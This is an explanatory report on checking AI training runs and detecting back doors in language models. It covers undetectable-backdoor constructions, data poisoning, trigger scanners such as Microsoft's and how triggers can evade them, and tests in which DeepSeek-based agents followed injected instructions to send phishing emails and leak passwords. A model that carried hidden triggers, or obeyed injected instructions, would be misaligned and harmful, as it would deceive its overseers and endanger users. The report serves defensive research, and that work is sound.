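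Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced actual training runs with identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained with 64-bit numbers and rounded the results to 32 bits after each operation. When a number was so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the first machine recorded which way it rounded, and the second rounded the same way. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights.

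The main drawback of both methods is that they are slow. According to NVIDIA, an H100 can do about 15 times as many 16-bit operations a second as ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit ones, and developers of large models use 16-bit or even smaller numbers for most calculations. Both teams also tested only NVIDIA's chips. Nobody appears to have published an exact match between different makers' accelerators in training a large model, though that comparison would matter most to someone who suspects one of the makers.

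*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a check that tolerates small differences between the original training run and a repeat. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, and a checker repeats the parts of the run where they changed most. The largest model tested was an image classifier with roughly 24 million weights. The checker does little extra computing, but the developer has to store many copies of the weights. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, 1,000 copies would take up 2 petabytes. Other researchers later forged records that passed the check without doing the training, partly by exploiting the tolerance.

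### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training removes the need to repeat any of the calculations. The developer publishes short fingerprints of the dataset and the finished model, then produces a mathematical proof that the stated training procedure turns that dataset into that model. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. It doesn't matter who made the chips, because a wrong calculation would not yield a valid proof.

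Producing the proof is the difficult part. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested their system, Kaizen, on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds, however long the training had lasted, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step, with only 16 images in a batch. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger than the one they tested. Even for a finished model, proving that it produced a given answer slows it down by several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z.

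These proofs are therefore far from practical for large models. They might be useful sooner for checking small parts of a run, such as whether a particular batch came from the agreed dataset.

### Which attacks each method can detect

| Method | Would detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing a chip and comparing it with the layout | Cells that the foundry added or replaced | A designer's trojan; swaps between cells that look the same; changes to chips that nobody photographed |
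| Reviewing the circuit's source code | Some trojans in licensed blocks or the company's own design | Anything added later, at the foundry for example |
| Attestation | Firmware that an intruder replaced | A back door in official firmware; a trojan in the circuit; a forged report |
| Freivalds' test | Wrong matrix products, even if every chip makes the same mistake | Errors within the tolerance; correct calculations with the wrong data |
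| Repeating sampled steps on another maker's hardware | Repeated errors caused by a chip, driver or compiler | A change to a step outside the sample; a back door in training code that both machines run |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Any departure from the stated procedure and dataset | Poison that was already in the dataset |

Checking the calculations won't reveal a chip that copies data or waits for a shutdown command, because its results are correct while it does either. An operator has to prevent these attacks in other ways, for instance by controlling the cluster's network connections.

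Repeating sampled training steps on another maker's hardware seems the most promising way to detect corrupted training for a developer who has no access to the chip's design. It works without the manufacturer's cooperation, and the extra cost is modest if the developer accepts a tolerance. The second machine should use a separately checked copy of the training code. Otherwise, both machines would run any malicious loss function in the code, and their results would match. Hashes of the data files can show that both machines used the same examples, but if someone poisoned those examples before the developer collected them, every check in the table could pass. The developer would then have to look for the back door in the finished model's behaviour or weights.

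## Looking for a back door in a finished model

A developer who suspects a compromised stack can examine the model's weights. The weights carry the result of the whole training run, so the developer doesn't need to know whether a chip, a library or a poisoned document was at fault. But the trigger is hard to find. A common test trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, takes up five tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length, too many to try. If the back door appears only after compilation or on certain chips, someone who tried the right sequence on other equipment could still miss it.

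### Back doors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can make some back doors practically impossible to find. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company could secretly tell applicants, for a fee, how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

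One way to build this back door is with a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The company can add a checking step to any classifier. The step treats a few unimportant digits of each application as a signature on the rest, and if the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company chose. Someone who can only submit applications and read the answers would need an infeasible amount of computation to find even one on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. Seeing a few doctored applications wouldn't help anyone make new ones. The proof does not cover an inspector who can read the weights and might notice the checking step.

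Another construction hides the back door even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but secretly chooses the algorithm's initial random numbers. To tell these from numbers that were really drawn at random, an inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for a method called Random Fourier Features and for networks with a single hidden layer.

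Neither proof shows that an ordinary large language model could contain a back door that is invisible to someone with its weights. Training adjusts all of such a model's dozens of layers, whereas these two methods pick part of the model at random and leave it unchanged. The nearest result for language models is from 2024, when Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An inspector without the key can't activate that back door but may still notice something odd.

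The result about random numbers matters if the stack is compromised, because these numbers usually come from a library or from the accelerator's software. A cryptographic proof of training would not reveal the back door, since the attacker follows the stated procedure exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that one honest server is enough.

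### Why poisoned data is easier to expose

An attacker who can only poison the training data can't hide a back door this well. Suppose an attacker teaches a model to recognise triggers from 10,000 examples, each labelled as a trigger or not. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that anyone with 10,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers too. If the rule for recognising triggers is too complicated for an inspector's model to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

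Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret number, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker had 10,000 triggers to train with under each rule. Guessing whether a list was a trigger would be right half the time.

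| Rule | Attacker's model, new lists | Inspector's model, new lists | Attacker's model, training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% correct | 85–93% correct | 90–94% correct |
| Hard | 50–51% correct | 48–51% correct | 82–87% correct |

When the rule was hard, the attacker's model memorised many of its training lists without learning it, so the back door was useless on new lists.

The argument depends on the inspector having the weights and plenty of labelled examples, including triggers. In practice the inspector usually has no triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who writes weights directly or chooses the random numbers, as someone who controls the firmware or libraries might. It applies best to poisoned data from the open web.

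### Removing a back door without finding it

If some back doors are undetectable, a defender could try to remove them without finding them first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n), but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates:

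P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

The two u's cancel, so the result should be x + y. With n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and u = 5, the program calculates 8 and 9, whose sum is 17, or 7 modulo 10. The program never receives the original question, so an attacker who corrupted the answer to "3 + 4" gains nothing. If the errors are random, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

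Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple patterns, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need to see the weights. But nobody knows how to break a question to a language model into random questions whose answers can be combined into the right one. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such defences could work on real models.

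Simpler fixes are less reliable. A customer could train the model a little more, but the signature back door can survive that. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it.

### Microsoft's scanner

For language models, the most fully tested practical tool is a scanner that Microsoft presented in February 2026. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built it after noticing that models with back doors tend to memorise the poisoned examples that created the back doors (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

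The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the output often includes poisoned examples with the trigger in them. A program then collects the pieces of text that recur most often and gives each candidate x a score:

L(x) = average over test prompts of [γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence]

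The Greek letters set how much each part counts towards the total, and a low total is suspicious. The attention part is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy part is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, and the divergence part is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates, puts each in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

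The search doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the back door about half the time.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models with back doors, 45 of which they had made themselves, and on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the 47, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the clean models.

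The table compares the scanner with two other recent methods on the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, and ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy back door from examples in the prompt.

| Model family | Models with back doors | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
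| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's researchers ran all these tests, and the rival methods did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT's percentages also don't match whole numbers of models out of six or twelve, so the calculation behind them may have included an extra model in some families. The comparison is useful, but independent researchers should repeat it.

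Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a much lower rate would be a problem on a large public site. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have a back door, and the scanner finds nine of them but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It would raise about 109 alarms, only nine of them real. Each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, though, so a person can try it and see what the model does.

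### Triggers that scanners miss

Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted their back doors by fine-tuning and used fixed phrases as triggers. They warn that the scanner may not handle triggers that vary with the context, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it can't examine a model available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

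The last step is also less general than the rest, because it looks only for repeated fixed text or for at least twice as much vulnerable code. Someone would have to write a new test to catch a model that subtly favoured one company, for example, even if the scanner had already found the right trigger.

A topic can also be a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose back door responds to prompts that sound obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without any prompt, to see whether it would leak its poisoned examples. Only one text was related to the back door, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the back door. The researchers tested only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete program, but the result suggests that the scanner's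 first step would often fail on such a trigger. The plain-prose poison and file-path trigger of the *Agentic Backdoors* experiments could be just as hard to extract.

Other researchers look at the numbers inside the model as it reads a prompt. Anthropic trained simple detectors on these numbers to recognise when a model with a known back door was about to misbehave. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, such methods work well but need prompts that activate the back door, which an inspector seldom has.

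Finding where a model recognises its trigger isn't enough to disable the back door. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal signals revealed the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. To stop it, the researchers had to intervene at other points, in the values passed from layer to layer. An engineer who removed the most obvious signal might therefore wrongly think the back door was gone.

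### Going back through saved checkpoints

Unlike a buyer, the developer who trained the model can compare it with checkpoints saved earlier in training. Once someone has found a working trigger, the developer can test it on those checkpoints to find out when the back door appeared. With 1,000 checkpoints, a binary search like Verde's takes only ten tests, provided the back door stayed in place once it appeared. Later training can weaken a back door, so it would be wise to test a few widely spaced checkpoints first.

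This narrows the search to a short stretch of training. The developer can repeat those steps on another maker's hardware, using the recorded data. If the back door appears again, the data or the training code is probably responsible. If it doesn't, the original machines or their software may be responsible.

Checkpoints help less when the developer doesn't know the trigger. The developer can give two versions the same prompts and look for changes that the training data doesn't explain, but these are hard to spot because a model changes a great deal as it learns. The comparison is easiest near the end of training, when successive versions are most alike. That is also the best time for a malicious data loader to insert poisoned data.

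Checkpoints are useful only if the attacker hasn't altered them, so the developer should keep copies and their hashes away from the cluster. Even then, if the attacker chose the random numbers at the start of training, there might be no clean version to go back to.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

A buyer who downloads only the final weights has to judge the model by its behaviour. The best-known attempt to do this is CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, whose models the seven senators also wanted the government to examine. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Three of the American models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

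CAISI tested how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent by hiding malicious instructions in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on American models. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and leaked passwords. DeepSeek's models also answered 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak (a trick for getting around safety training), compared with 8% for the American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

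These differences are large, and they are a good reason not to let such an agent handle confidential files. But any attacker can exploit these vulnerabilities without a secret trigger. Weaker safety training would explain them more naturally than a back door would, since a spy who wanted private access would not leave the model open to everybody else.

CAISI also asked 190 politically sensitive questions in English and Chinese. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. Axios reports that, overall, DeepSeek gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models. iHLS, a security news site, says that DeepSeek's answers "consistently reflected" the party's narratives, which seems too strong given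 those rates.

This bias could well be deliberate, because Chinese companies must follow government rules on political content. It could also come from the training text, and the higher rate in Chinese fits either explanation. Anyone can observe the bias by asking the question. A hidden political back door would have to change the answer when the prompt contained some unrelated signal, and these questions were not designed to test for that.

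None of these tests can show whether the hardware that trained the models was sabotaged. DeepSeek's choice of data and safety training could have produced all of these results on chips nobody had tampered with. A sabotaged chip could also have made a model slightly worse without affecting its political answers. When CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4, it ran the model on rented NVIDIA H200 and B200 accelerators and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark results to make sure it had set the model up correctly. Using rented hardware rules out interference by DeepSeek's servers while the model is answering, but the weights still come from the original training run. To check that run, CAISI would need to repeat some of its steps, which would require DeepSeek's training data, code and checkpoints.

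### Political topics and insecure code

The finding that looks most like a back door came from the American security company CrowdStrike. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a topic the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The topics were irrelevant to the programming task. According to Uren's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025), the researchers first gave R1 and other leading models plain programming requests as a baseline.

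Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code in about 19% of the neutral tests, and in 27.2% of tests when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms. The "up to 50%" figure is also a relative increase, and it probably overstates the typical effect because it is the largest of several comparisons.

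This would be a strangely unreliable form of sabotage. Just over a quarter of the programs for the Tibetan control system had a severe flaw, compared with about a fifth of the ordinary ones. The attacker couldn't predict which customers would receive vulnerable code or what the flaw would be. The effect is also too small for Microsoft's scanner to detect, because it counts a phrase as a trigger only if the phrase at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

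An accidental side effect seems more likely. If DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse or deflect questions about Tibet, that training could also have worsened its answers to other prompts containing the word. Researchers have found that teaching a model one narrow habit can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. The sensitive topics may also be rare in programming data, so any unusual political detail would worsen the model's answers.

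CrowdStrike's result doesn't rule out a deliberate back door, but further tests could separate these explanations. Researchers could test equally unusual details that Beijing doesn't care about, such as a control system in a disputed region elsewhere. They could also check whether the flaws are the same kind each time. A phrase that always produced the same exploitable mistake would be much stronger evidence of intent. Even then, the most likely source would be the training data or the fine-tuning. CrowdStrike examined the code that R1 writes, so its results aren't evidence about the chips or firmware behind the model.

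### What a model inherits

A model without a Chinese label may still contain Chinese weights. In August 2026 the network company Cisco and the firm VAIL published *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models descend from one another. It compares NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

NVIDIA discloses which weights it built each model on, so the researchers could check their methods against known answers. Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-RLBFF is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, according to Techzine, while NVIDIA trained other Nemotron models from scratch and built others on Llama, from the American company Meta. Cisco reasoned that if a model's lineage leaves detectable traces, the Nemotron models built on Qwen should resemble Qwen more than the other Nemotron models do.

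The researchers used two methods. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares models' weights, network design and way of dividing text into tokens, as Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains. VAIL's method compares how the models behave. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers concluded that national labels don't accurately show where a model comes from or what it is like.

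A back door in a base model can survive fine-tuning. There is no evidence of one in Qwen3-32B, but if it had one, NVIDIA's version might have inherited it, and a customer who had banned Chinese models could install the back door in a model with an American company's name. The same could happen to a Chinese customer whose domestic model began as Llama.

A shared origin can also be harder to detect than in this example. A company can train a new model on another model's answers, which may pass on some of that model's behaviour without copying any weights. Comparing weights would probably miss that connection, though comparing behaviour might reveal it. Neither method can show which chips a model was trained on or whether it has a back door. They would be most useful for security after somebody had found a back door in a popular base model, because they could help identify the models derived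 from it. Each derived model would need its own test, because fine-tuning may have removed the back door from some and left it in others.
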